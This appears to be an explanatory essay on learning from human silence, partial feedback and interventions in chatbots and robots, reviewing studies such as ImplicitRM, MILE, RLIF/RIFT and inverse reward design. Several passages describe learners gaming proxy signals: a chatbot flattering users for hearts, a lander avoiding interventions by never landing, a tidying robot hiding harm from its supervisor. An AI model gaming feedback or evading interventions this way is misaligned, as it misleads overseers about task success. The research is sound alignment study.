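Another option is to tell trainers how the learner will interpret their silence. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues showed 26 people recordings of Pac-Man and asked them to press one key for a correct move and another for a bad one. On average they pressed neither key 30% of the time. A learning program then used their judgements to guide its play over 1,000 games.

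The program did better when it counted silence as "good", even when the researchers had told the people judging the moves that silence would mean "could have done better". People may tend to be silent when they are content, whatever their instructions. But the program's starting assumption could also explain the result. Before any feedback, the program gave each move an even chance of being good. That was probably too low for these recordings, because the recorded moves were much better than random ones, and a program that counted every move as good also did better than one that counted every move as bad. Counting silence as "good" would have corrected the assumption even if the silences meant nothing.

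The instructions didn't improve the judgements either. On one of the two boards, the program averaged 426 points with no human help and 462 with judgements from people who had no instructions about silence. The average was 459 when the researchers had told people that silence would mean a poor move, and 447 when they had said it would mean an acceptable one. The second board showed the same pattern. An owner who agrees that silence means yes might therefore not object as reliably as the robot needs, although the participants here had only just heard the rule and had no chance to practise it.

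Researchers have also looked for evidence in what silent trainers do. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a 2024 survey, describes systems that learn from gestures, facial expressions and emotions. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), a robot learned from electrical activity in an observer's brain, including the response people produce when they notice an error. Late in training, it performed about as well with several observers as a robot that received frequent programmed rewards. Results varied between people, perhaps because some produced weaker signals or were less engaged. Such a signal might help with the tidying robot's hardest case, because an owner who notices the missing papers but politely says nothing could still react to them, unlike one who never looks in the bin.

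## Can the silence of ordinary users train a language model?

The people who trained the cartoon dog knew they were training it, but most chatbot users only want an answer, and rating it would interrupt what they are doing. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. They pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Meta's chatbot lets users put a heart on a reply, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about one message in a thousand gets one. Users of BlenderBot, an earlier chatbot, gave ratings more often. According to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), they gave a thumbs up to 2.6% of its messages and a thumbs down to 2.2%, but only 31% of users rated any.

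The replies that users rate aren't typical. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where users bond with the chatbot, and that users often give one as they say goodbye. This is selection bias, because whether a reply gets a heart depends on more than whether the user liked it. Suppose users like 90% of factual answers and 60% of birthday poems, but put a heart on one in a thousand of the factual answers they like and one in fifty of the poems they like. Poems then get hearts 1.2% of the time and factual answers 0.09%, so a program that counts silence as dislike will rate poems about 13 times as highly, although users like them less.

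Developers usually turn verdicts into training through a reward model, a program that predicts how much people would like a reply. The chatbot then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Conventional reward models learn from raters who compare pairs of replies, so every reply in the data has a verdict. Han and colleagues instead trained one on data from Meta's users, labeling a reply 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it didn't. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with how often users gave hearts. Training the chatbot on this score, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, raised the rate of hearts by up to 28%.

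However, the reward model predicted hearts, which are an imperfect measure of satisfaction. It sometimes gave a chatbot a lower score for rightly refusing a request, since users seldom reward refusals. Training the chatbot too hard on this score could also lead it to end messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

### Liked, but not copied

A company can also record what users do with a reply, such as copying it. Copying usually means that the user liked the reply, but no action reliably shows dislike. Statisticians call such data positive-unlabelled, because some cases are known positives and the rest are an unknown mixture of positives and negatives. Positive-unlabelled learning tries to use this data to tell positives from negatives.

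Most methods for doing so assume that hidden positives are equally common throughout the unlabelled cases. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is wrong for chatbots. People copy good answers to factual questions into their notes, but they rarely copy anything from a friendly chat, even one they enjoyed. An uncopied chat reply is therefore more likely than an uncopied factual answer to be one that somebody liked.

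Their method, ImplicitRM, treats a copy as the product of two facts, each either 1 or 0:

copied = liked × acts

Here "acts" means that the user would copy this reply if they liked it. A user copies a reply only if they both like it and act, so a copied reply must be one that the user liked. Silence leaves three possibilities, and ImplicitRM divides every silent case among them in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose a user has a 0.6 probability of liking a certain reply, whether or not they act. The table shows how the silent cases divide if users act 30% of the time and if they act 90% of the time.

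| Hidden group | Share of silent cases, users act 30% | Share of silent cases, users act 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it, but doesn't act | 51% | 13% |
| Disliked it, but would have copied a reply they liked | 15% | 78% |
| Disliked it, and wouldn't have copied it anyway | 34% | 9% |

If a is the probability of acting, the top row comes from

P(liked | not copied) = 0.6 × (1 − a) / (1 − 0.6 × a)

which gives 0.42/0.82, or about 0.51, when a is 0.3, and 0.06/0.46, or about 0.13, when a is 0.9. Silence is certain after a reply that the user disliked and has probability 1 − a after one that the user liked, so the likelihood ratio is 1/(1 − a), or about 1.4 in the first case and 10 in the second. Users who copy what they like and ignore the rest resemble the reward-focused dog trainers. Their silence always counts against the reply, but it counts for very little if they hardly ever copy anything.

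ImplicitRM estimates both probabilities for each reply using two small neural networks on top of a fixed language model, one for liking and one for acting. At each training step it uses their current estimates to divide the silent cases among the three groups, then adjusts both networks to fit that division. In the 30% example, the first network learns from a silent case as if it were 51% liked and 49% disliked, instead of treating it as a definite dislike.

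### Recovering hidden verdicts

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets in which every reply had a score. They split the scores into "liked" and "disliked", then hid the verdict on all the disliked replies and some of the liked ones. Each method learned from what remained and predicted the true verdicts on separate test replies. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true verdicts that the predictions account for.

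| Dataset | Silence counted as dislike | Best earlier method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Counting silence as dislike did badly, but earlier methods had already closed most of the gap with ImplicitRM. Its advantage over counting silence as dislike was largest when feedback was scarce. On UltraFeedback, the difference in R² was about 0.65 when users responded to 10% of the replies they liked, and about 0.10 when they responded to 90%. Even 10% is high compared with the rate of hearts at Meta.

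The researchers also tested the method with one part removed at a time. One variant assumed that no silent user had liked the reply, and the other did not learn how likely users were to act. R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.79 to 0.68 with one variant and 0.65 with the other, and on HelpSteer it fell from 0.31 to 0.24 and 0.22. Both parts therefore seem to help, but it is less clear which helps more, because the paper's table and text label the two variants in opposite ways.

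A bigger problem is that the silence was simulated. The chance that a simulated user acted depended only on whether the user liked the reply, and the researchers then hid or revealed verdicts at random to reach the rate they wanted. A good factual answer and a good joke were therefore equally likely to be copied, so the simulation left out the difference that motivated ImplicitRM. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the verdict was based on how harmful the reply was, but real users who ask for something harmful may copy the harmful answer and ignore a safe one.

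### Why silence can't separate liking from acting

Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM is unbiased, meaning that its measure of error is on average the same as if every verdict were visible. The proof assumes that the probabilities of the hidden groups are correct. But calculating those probabilities requires knowing how likely users are to like each reply, which is what the reward model is supposed to estimate.

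Copies and silences alone can't show how often users copy the replies they like. Suppose users copy a certain kind of reply 18% of the time. It could be that 60% of them like it and 30% of those copy it, that 90% like it and 20% of those copy it, or that 20% like it and 90% of those copy it. All three cases give the same 18%, so more data of the same kind won't distinguish between them.

The training procedure doesn't distinguish between them either. If the networks begin with 60% liking and 30% acting, ImplicitRM counts the 18% who copied as having liked the reply, along with 51% of the 82% who didn't. These add up to 60%, so the estimate doesn't change. If the networks begin with 90% and 20%, the same calculation gives 90%. The equations also stay the same if "liked" and "acts" are swapped, so they don't determine which network estimates liking and which estimates acting.

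The older assumption, that pleased users act at the same rate on every kind of reply, makes it possible to estimate how many users a kind of reply pleases. If some replies please everybody and users copy those 30% of the time, then 30% is the rate for all pleased users, and a kind of reply that users copy 18% of the time must please 60% of them. The simulated silence roughly fitted this assumption, which may be part of why ImplicitRM did well on it. Real users don't fit it, according to Wang and colleagues' own argument about factual questions and friendly chats.

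Otherwise, the learner needs evidence other than silence. The dog-training program I-SABL could infer what a trainer's silence meant because it had learned from explicit rewards and punishments which actions were right. A chatbot company could ask a random sample of users whether they liked the reply. If 60% liked it, 18% of all users copied it, and nobody who disliked it did, then 30% of the users who liked it copied it.

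### Reading the next message

People who never press a button often react in what they type next. Nam and colleagues looked for sentiment in these follow-up messages and found a signal in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as the buttons gave. About 7% were negative and only 1% positive, perhaps because a complaint can get the user a better answer while praise gets them nothing. A follow-up without a complaint is therefore likely to be mild evidence that the answer was good, whereas a user's not copying an answer is evidence that it was bad. But a third of the conversations had only one user message, so there was no follow-up to read.

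*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) trained a model this way in a game. A person described some of ten abstract shapes, usually over several messages, and the model had to select them. After each round of games, a copy of the original model reread the conversations and judged each action by what the person typed next. Training on the actions that seemed to please people raised the share of successful games from 31% to 82% over six rounds. The original model still succeeded in only 33% of games at the end, so the improvement didn't come simply from players learning to give clearer instructions.

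The researchers told the judging model that people often show approval by moving on to the next stage. That was reasonable in this game, because players could see at once which shapes the model had selected. In versions with a separate label for neutral reactions, the researchers gave neutral actions no reward or left them out of training. They also left out the last action of every game, since nothing followed it. Training on negative reactions as well made the results worse, perhaps because learning that one selection was wrong doesn't show which of the many others was right.

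*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) tried treating the last reply in a conversation, the one the user didn't answer, as a bad reply. The researchers used BlenderBot's conversations to train a program that picked the reply most likely to get an answer. Human judges liked the program's choices no better than the original chatbot's replies, and the share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5%. Provoking people may keep them typing, and a user who leaves may have what they came for.

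### How much can follow-ups teach?

Users' reactions in ordinary conversations are less clear than reactions in a game about shapes. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. More than half of these messages contained feedback, but praise was rare, and some of it came from users encouraging a chatbot to break its own rules. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, also detected feedback poorly. It found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged had none.

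Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model rewrite replies that users had complained about, either using the complaint or starting from scratch, and trained smaller models on the results. Using the complaints gave better scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, but worse scores in all four on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. One explanation they offer is that WildBench's requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes may follow the requests less closely.

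Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the AI judges that usually compare such replies. A stronger model fixed the problem 89% of the time when it saw users' real complaints and 70% when it didn't, while a weaker model fixed it 53% and 26% of the time. Yet when only the reply written with feedback had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that reply in 34% of the stronger model's cases and 54% of the weaker one's. The same AI model, given different instructions, had also decided which replies fixed the problem, and its decisions on the real conversations agreed only weakly with a human check. Agreement was high for errors the researchers had planted themselves, so the evidence there is firmer. The judge still chose the corrected reply to those errors only 55% of the time for the stronger model.

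Even clear feedback may not apply to every user. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has revealed a personal preference, not a fault in the recipe. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated that only 48% of the feedback they collected would apply to all users who asked the same question.

Other researchers are more optimistic about learning at scale. *WildReward* (2026) reports that reward models trained on ordinary conversations matched or beat conventional ones, including some that were far larger. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses no separate judgment of the reply. Its method compares how likely the model is to write each word of its reply with and without seeing the user's follow-up. If a user who asked for a plain yes or no objects to getting a full sentence, the extra words become less likely and the model learns to drop them. The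 model learns nothing from a follow-up that changes none of these probabilities.

*Learning through Discernment*, the November 2026 study of a small model that ignores silence, shows why it can be safer to ignore unclear reactions too. In one experiment, the model practised buying products in a simulated shop, and a separate program used the customers' reactions to decide which attempts it should learn from. Some customers warmly thanked the model for trying after it had failed. An early version of the program counted such thanks as approval, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night's training. A later version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result, and if not, the model learned nothing from that attempt. For two weeks, four of the five runs with this version stayed close to a model trained on the true outcomes, but by day 60 they had lost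 most of their gains. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, though the study doesn't establish that this was the cause.

All the customers in the study were simulated. Those in the shop always knew whether the purchase was right, but those in a second test, on customer service, couldn't see the records that the model was supposed to change. The program recognized their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it chose as lessons were failures.

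## What does a supervisor say by not stepping in?

Most chatbot users aren't looking out for mistakes, but a robot's supervisor is usually there to catch them, often with a stop button or a controller in hand. The supervisor chooses many times a minute not to step in, and roboticists have tried to learn from those choices as well as from the interventions.

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat whatever a person does around a robot as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed them, and assume that people tend to choose options with good results. On this view, someone who could have switched the robot off and didn't has chosen to leave it running.

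### Leaving the robot running as a choice

To interpret a person's choice, the learner needs to know the choice set, which is everything the person could have done. It also needs what Jeon and colleagues call a grounding function, which maps each option to robot behaviour. This is necessary because a reward function can't score a button press directly, only what the robot does. Pressing the off button maps to what the robot had done so far, followed by standing still. Not pressing it maps to the robot carrying out the rest of its plan.

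The probability of each choice then depends on how good its result would be:

P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Let β be 1 and let standing still be worth 0. The owner of a tidying robot will leave a plan worth 1 running 73% of the time and a plan worth −1 running 27% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.27/0.73, or about 0.37, so a robot that put the chance of a bad plan at 20% should lower it to about 8% if the owner doesn't press the button.

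However, the owner has only compared the robot's plan with switching it off. Suppose the robot is carrying cups to the kitchen by either a good route worth 3 or a clumsy one worth 1. With only an off button, the owner leaves the robot running 95% of the time on the good route and 73% of the time on the clumsy one, because a clumsy delivery is still better than none. The likelihood ratio of the clumsy route to the good one is therefore 0.77. If the owner can also push the robot onto the good route, the two figures drop to 49% and 11%, and the ratio drops to 0.23. Not stepping in is therefore much stronger evidence of a good route when the owner had an easy way to improve a bad one.

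The 49% is suspiciously low. It implies that an owner will push the robot onto the good route about half the time even when it is already there, because the formula leaves out the effort of pushing. Jeon and colleagues note that their model could include this effort.

One experiment tested whether a robot can learn from the options a person passed over. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, a person could either correct the robot's path or switch it off. A robot that considered the unused option learned more about the reward function than one that considered only the feedback it got. For example, if the person corrected the path when they could have switched the robot off, reaching the goal was probably important. But when the simulated person picked the type of feedback at random, a robot that assumed the choice was deliberate drew badly wrong conclusions.

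### Options the supervisor never had

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

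In their simulations, a person demonstrated routes across a grid and the robot made various mistakes about which routes the person had considered. Most of these mistakes didn't change the robot's behaviour, and some kinds were harmless on average. The worst kind could leave the robot believing the opposite of the truth. In one test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so demonstrated a long one that crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava, and learned a badly wrong reward function.

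These experiments used demonstrations, but the same argument applies to silence. An owner who is out in the garden has no button to press, so their silence has a likelihood ratio of 1. A robot that wrongly assumes the owner is standing by the button will use 0.37 instead. Freedman and colleagues point out that a robot can easily detect its mistake if the person does something it had thought impossible, and can then fall back on safe behaviour. The robot can't detect its mistake this way when the person is silent, because it always considers doing nothing possible.

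### The effort of stepping in

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, include the supervisor's effort. They imagine a household robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop. A person is likely to step in, but less likely if the jar is plastic, because less is at stake. In their model, people step in when their own action looks better than the one they expect from the robot by more than the trouble of intervening:

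P(step in) = Φ(A − c)

Here A is the value of the action the person would take, minus the average value of what they think the robot might do, and c is the effort. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution function, turns the difference between A and c into a probability, which is 50% when A equals c and approaches 100% as A grows. The full model also averages over the different actions the person might take.

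| Advantage of the person's own action (A) | Chance of staying silent, effort 0.5 | Chance of staying silent, effort 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 31% | 98% |
| 2 | 7% | 84% |
| 4 | Less than 0.1% | 16% |

Suppose a robot thinks there is a 20% chance that its supervisor could do better by 1, and an 80% chance that the supervisor could do no better. If stepping in takes little effort, one silence lowers the 20% to 10%. If stepping in takes an effort of 3, one silence leaves the 20% almost unchanged. That silence is still useful evidence that the supervisor couldn't do better by 4, so it can help to rule out a disaster even though it is weak evidence about small mistakes.

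Korkmaz and Bıyık chose c themselves rather than measuring anyone's effort. They set it to 3 for a simulated moon lander and to between 60 and 150 for robot arms, where the values were on a different scale. In simulation, they adjusted c to keep interventions below 30%. A robot in somebody's home would have to estimate c from its owner's behavior.

### Silence about an action nobody has seen yet

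The formula uses the action the supervisor expects because the supervisor has to decide whether to step in before the robot moves. Korkmaz and Bıyık consider this realistic, since a robot can't check every movement with a human first. But it means silence is evidence about the expected action, which may not be the one the robot takes.

For example, an owner thinks the robot has a 95% chance of putting some loose papers on the shelf, as the owner would, and a 5% chance of recycling them, which would be worse by 4. The expected advantage of stepping in is 0.05 × 4, or 0.2, and the effort of stepping in is 0.5, so the owner stays silent 62% of the time. That figure is the same whether the robot is about to shelve the papers or recycle them. The robot can infer that the owner wasn't expecting trouble, but it learns nothing about whether recycling is acceptable. If the owner had been sure that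 the robot would recycle the papers, the owner would have stayed silent only about 0.02% of the time, and the robot could have learned a great deal from silence.

MILE trains one neural network to estimate what the supervisor would do and another to estimate what the supervisor expects the robot to do. The first network is also the robot's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. Training adjusts both networks until the formula predicts when the supervisor stepped in and when they stayed silent, and it also trains the policy to copy what the supervisor did after stepping in. Silent moments therefore affect the policy, but only through an estimate of what the supervisor expected at the time.

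In four simulated tasks, MILE matched or beat earlier methods, but it had an advantage because the simulated supervisors followed its own formula. In a test with a real robot arm and one human supervisor, the robot had to fit an eight-sided block through a tight hole. With MILE, it reached 80% success after four rounds of training with three supervised attempts each, while other imitation learning methods improved little.

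Korkmaz and Bıyık also asked ten people to supervise the arm. MILE predicted their interventions better than a neural network without the formula, and better than always predicting that they wouldn't step in. The participants had first watched three of the robot's attempts, so they had some idea of what it would do. The researchers assume in their model that supervisors accurately forecast what the robot will do, and they leave the effects of wrong forecasts to future work.

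### The lander that never lands

Some methods don't model the supervisor and just train the robot to avoid interventions. One of these, RLIF, gives the robot a reward of −1 when a person steps in and 0 the rest of the time. This works if avoiding interventions amounts to doing the task well. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows how it can fail otherwise. In one of the paper's simulations, a supervisor stops a moon lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. The lander trained with RLIF learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

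Their explanation is geometric. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often the robot takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible policies form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. The rate of interventions rises evenly in one direction across the solid, so the policies with the lowest rate make up a face, or sometimes just an edge or a corner. Avoiding interventions gets the robot to that face but gives it no way to choose among the policies there.

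Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true reward between any two policies on this face. The smaller the difference, the more informative the supervisor. A supervisor who stops every departure from the ideal policy leaves only that policy, so the difference is zero. An owner might instead stop the tidying robot only when it is about to break something. Tidying well (worth 10, say), tidying but recycling papers the owner needs (worth 4) and standing still all day (worth 0) are then all on the face, and the difference is 10. If the owner starts to stop the recycling too, that policy is no longer on the face, but the difference is still 10 because an emergency stop can't correct a robot that is standing still.

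RLIF has no reason to prefer one policy on the face to another, and its mathematics favours whichever is most random. The researchers' alternative, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from a prior policy, such as one that the robot learned by imitating people. It adds a small penalty for departing from that policy:

score = −(interventions) − ω × (departure from the prior policy)

With a small ω, the robot avoids interventions first and otherwise follows its prior policy. In a single decision, for example, the prior policy might land gently 80% of the time, hover 15% and dive 5%, and the supervisor might stop only dives. RLIF would then land and hover equally often, while RIFT would keep the prior policy's ratio of landing to hovering and land 84% of the time (0.80/0.95).

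Pronovost and colleagues also made the supervisor less reliable. The table shows how often each method then completed the task when nobody was supervising it.

| Supervisor during training | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Always stops the robot when it should | 66% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the steps that call for a stop | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of them | 20% | 95% |
| Stops the robot 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
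| Wrongly stops about 99% of good attempts | 59% | 61% |

RIFT performed well even when the supervisor failed to stop bad actions. Missing most of these actions lowers their average penalty, but acceptable actions still carry no penalty, so the robot can tell the two apart with enough practice. Wrongful stops did more damage because they ended attempts early and hid what would have come next. RLIF's results varied widely between training runs, so the differences between its rows are less certain than its overall disadvantage.

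The supervisors were all simulated, and RIFT's success depended on a useful prior policy. When the researchers gave RIFT a prior policy that contained no information beyond the intervention signal, its success rate started near 50% and hardly improved. They also proved that no rule for choosing among the remaining policies is right for every possible task. A prior policy can also include bad behavior. If the tidying robot already recycles papers and the owner never stops it, RIFT will tend to preserve that behavior.

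### When people actually step in

MILE's formula and the standard simulated supervisor in the RIFT experiments both model people as responding to how good the robot's next action is. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) checked this against real behaviour. Eight people familiar with remote-controlled robots supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, such as picking up a can. The researchers also trained a separate program to estimate how close the arm was to success at each moment.

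Every participant tended to take over just after a period in which the arm had stopped getting closer to success or had started getting further from it. The arm's current action was about as close to the best available one when people took over as when they left it alone.

A model based on recent progress also predicted takeovers better than one based on the current action, but neither was accurate. The progress model's takeover predictions were right 17.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the other model and 8.4% for random guesses. People usually kept waiting even when the arm seemed to be stalling, so not stepping in at a given moment is weak evidence that they were satisfied with its progress.

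People also didn't always have a better action in mind when they stepped in, although MILE assumes they do. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, and 30% of takeovers left the arm further from success. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat corrections as hints about what to try. Their learning method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus to actions that people took while in control. It keeps a separate estimate of each action's value without the bonus, because otherwise the robot might assign high value to the mistakes that led people to take over. In their experiments, Q-OIL succeeded more often than the alternatives and needed less human help. It also received a reward whenever the task succeeded, so it didn't have to work out what it meant when people didn't step in.

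If supervisors mainly watch for progress, their silence may have little to do with whether they approve of the robot's methods. An owner might step in at 60% of apparent stalls and at no other time. A robot that reads each paper before deciding where it goes might seem stuck on half of all evenings, so the owner would leave it alone on 70% of evenings. A robot that sweeps everything into the recycling would never seem stuck, so the owner would never interrupt it. A learner that tries to avoid interventions would come to prefer sweeping, even if the owner wants the papers kept and can see all the harm the robot does.

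The study's tasks offered no obvious way to succeed unacceptably, so it doesn't show that people would overlook a robot that did. According to the paper, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers had told them to do so, the finding partly reflects the instructions.

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) offers some independent support for this. In the study, 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could step in once per tunnel by giving it a new destination. Novices stepped in earlier than people with more experience, and explained their decisions by visible signs such as the robot stalling or getting close to an obstacle. The others gave the robot more time to recover. Everyone saw the same recordings, so the difference came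 from the supervisors, although only five of them were highly experienced. A long silence from a novice is therefore better evidence that nothing looks wrong than the same silence from an expert, who may have noticed a problem and decided to wait.

Equally skilled people can also disagree about when to intervene. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) recommends that researchers predict the distribution of many people's judgements instead of looking for a single correct moment.

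Some people hardly step in at all. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people using an AI agent for 400 web tasks, such as finding a flight or a job. They sorted the users into four groups. Collaborative users stepped in briefly and handed control back, and hands-on users stepped in often. Takeover users stepped in late and tended to finish the task themselves, while hands-off users rarely stepped in.

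A long silence can come just before a person gives up on the agent, as it did with the takeover users. Some users also hadn't made their preferences clear at the start. They asked for toothpaste without naming a brand, and specified one only after seeing the agent do something they didn't want. Before then, the agent couldn't have learned much from their silence about which brand they wanted.

Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict when a user would step in, and people rated a web agent that used these predictions 36.8% more useful. The researchers left the hands-off group out of the training and test data. A model could predict those users' silence almost perfectly by learning that they never intervene, but its predictions would not show which of the agent's actions they minded.

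## Does leaving a feature out of an explanation mean it does not matter?

When people do speak up, they often give a reason, which names only some of the features involved. An owner might say that today's desk is better than yesterday's because the surface is clear, without mentioning that the papers are gone. The robot can treat that reason as complete and infer that the papers don't matter, or it can treat it as information about the surface only and infer nothing about the papers.

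Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, built a learner that treats an explanation as a complete list of the features that mattered. They wanted to get more information from pairwise comparisons, which show a reward model which of two things somebody prefers but not why. In their main task, a user compares two mushrooms, picks one and names the features that decided the choice. The learner treats all other features as irrelevant, so it generates new comparisons by swapping them between the two mushrooms and keeping the user's choice the same.

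### Swapping the unmentioned features

Their smallest example compares two mushrooms with two features each, (0, 1) and (10, 2). The user prefers the first mushroom and says the first feature decided it, perhaps because that feature measures poison. The learner swaps the second feature between the mushrooms to get (0, 2) and (10, 1), and records that the user would prefer (0, 2).

Suppose the user's score is w₁ times the first feature plus w₂ times the second. The preferred mushroom then wins by

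original pair: −10w₁ − w₂

swapped pair: −10w₁ + w₂

The original pair alone fits both a user who dislikes the first feature and one who ignores the first and dislikes the second (w₁ = 0, w₂ = −1). The swapped pair rules out the second user. Together, the two pairs show only that w₂ is less than ten times the size of w₁. But a reward model trained on both will fit them best with w₂ at zero, because any other value worsens the fit to one pair more than it improves the fit to the other.

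The learner can swap each unmentioned feature or leave it alone, so k unmentioned features turn one comparison into as many as 2^k. With six features, one comparison becomes up to 32 if the user names one feature, and up to 8 if the user names three. If all six matter, there is nothing to swap. The method therefore helps most when few features matter.

Peng and colleagues first tested the method with simulated users and mushrooms that had six features, such as colour, smell and weight. In the full method, users also answered questions about which mushroom was better on individual features. This method learned to pick out the best mushrooms from fewer comparisons than a learner given only the user's choices, and its advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. Using either the swaps or the feature questions alone gave smaller gains.

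The simulated users always named the right features, so the next test used descriptions that real people had written for a flight-booking task with eight features. One person wrote "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops", without mentioning price or airline. GPT-4 turned each description into a list of relevant features. Across 20 reward functions, the method again learned faster than one using choices alone.

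Finally, 36 people answered 30 mushroom comparisons each, in three groups of 12. The method worked with their answers too. People who also gave preferences about features found the task harder, slower and more frustrating than people who only chose mushrooms. People who also described the deciding features in words did not differ reliably from those who only chose, but a moderate difference could easily go undetected with 12 people per group.

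However, the researchers gave these participants each reward function and taught them to calculate a mushroom's score from it, so they could see exactly which features counted. If they left a feature out, it was probably irrelevant, but someone explaining their own preferences has no such list to check.

### Irrelevant here or irrelevant everywhere

The learner can invent the new comparisons in two ways. It can swap only the values that the two mushrooms have, which assumes that the unmentioned features were irrelevant in this comparison. Or it can give those features any value, which assumes that they are irrelevant in general. Peng and colleagues chose the narrower assumption because it is more cautious, and left comparing the two methods to later work.

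A small example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose a user's score for a mushroom is its taste, minus 100 if it is poisonous. Two safe mushrooms have tastes of 3 and 1. The user prefers the first for its taste and never mentions poison. Under the narrow assumption, the learner swaps one mushroom's "safe" for the other's, which changes nothing, so it learns nothing about poison. Under the general assumption, it also invents a comparison between a poisonous mushroom with a taste of 3 and a safe one with a taste of 1, and records that the user prefers the poisonous one. The user's real scores for these are −97 and 1. Once the learner has added every combination of poisonous and safe, the best-fitting weight for poison is zero, so a learner looking for the highest score has no reason to avoid poison.

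When both mushrooms are safe, a user who dreads poison and one who doesn't care about it are equally unlikely to mention it, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If the rejected mushroom had been poisonous, a user who dreaded poison would almost certainly have mentioned it, and leaving it out would have been strong evidence that the user didn't care. An omission therefore has its own kind of coverage, which is the chance that the feature would have been mentioned if it mattered.

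The narrow assumption isn't completely safe either. Suppose the tastier mushroom contains 1 microgram of a toxin, the other contains 2, and anything below 50 is harmless, so the user ignores the toxin. The learner swaps the two amounts, and the new pair pushes the toxin's weight towards zero. In a linear reward model, like the ones in these experiments, the same weight applies to 2 micrograms and to 500. The learner assumed only that the toxin was irrelevant in this comparison, but the model then treats it as irrelevant everywhere.

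A user may consider a feature, leave it out of the explanation, and still give it some weight. A shopper who picks the tastier mushroom and mentions only taste may care a little about price, but not mention it because taste was enough to decide. It is safer to conclude only the inequality from the two pairs, which is that price didn't matter enough to change this choice.

### A terrain the designer never thought of

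Engineers often tell a robot what they want by writing a reward function, which can also leave things out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She has only dirt paths and lawns in mind, so her reward function doesn't penalise lava, and a robot that takes it literally may drive into lava.

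Inverse reward design treats the function as evidence about what Alice wants, and only in the situations she designed it for. It assumes that designers tend to choose functions that lead to good behaviour there:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

Here β measures how good the designer is at choosing. No route on the training map crosses lava, so the true value of the robot's behaviour on that map is the same whether Alice hates lava, likes it or doesn't mind. The robot's belief about lava therefore doesn't change. It does learn about grass, because a designer who liked grass would probably not have written a function that makes the robot avoid it.

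The same argument covers features that always occurred together in training. In one test, the robot had two sensors that gave the same reading for every square on the training map. A reward function that used only one sensor would have produced the same behaviour as one that used only the other, so leaving a sensor out was no evidence about whether it mattered. When the readings differed on a new map, the robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised. If every green mushroom so far has been zesty, a user who says "because it's green" may really care about the zesty flavour.

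Uncertainty about lava keeps the robot out of it only if the robot also plans cautiously. Suppose a short route takes 4 steps and crosses one square of lava, while a long route takes 8 steps and avoids it. Each step loses 1 point, and the robot thinks lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 points. The lava's average value is 0, so a robot that maximises its average score takes the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot judge each route by its worst case. Here that is −14 for the short route and −8 for the long one, so the robot takes the long route.

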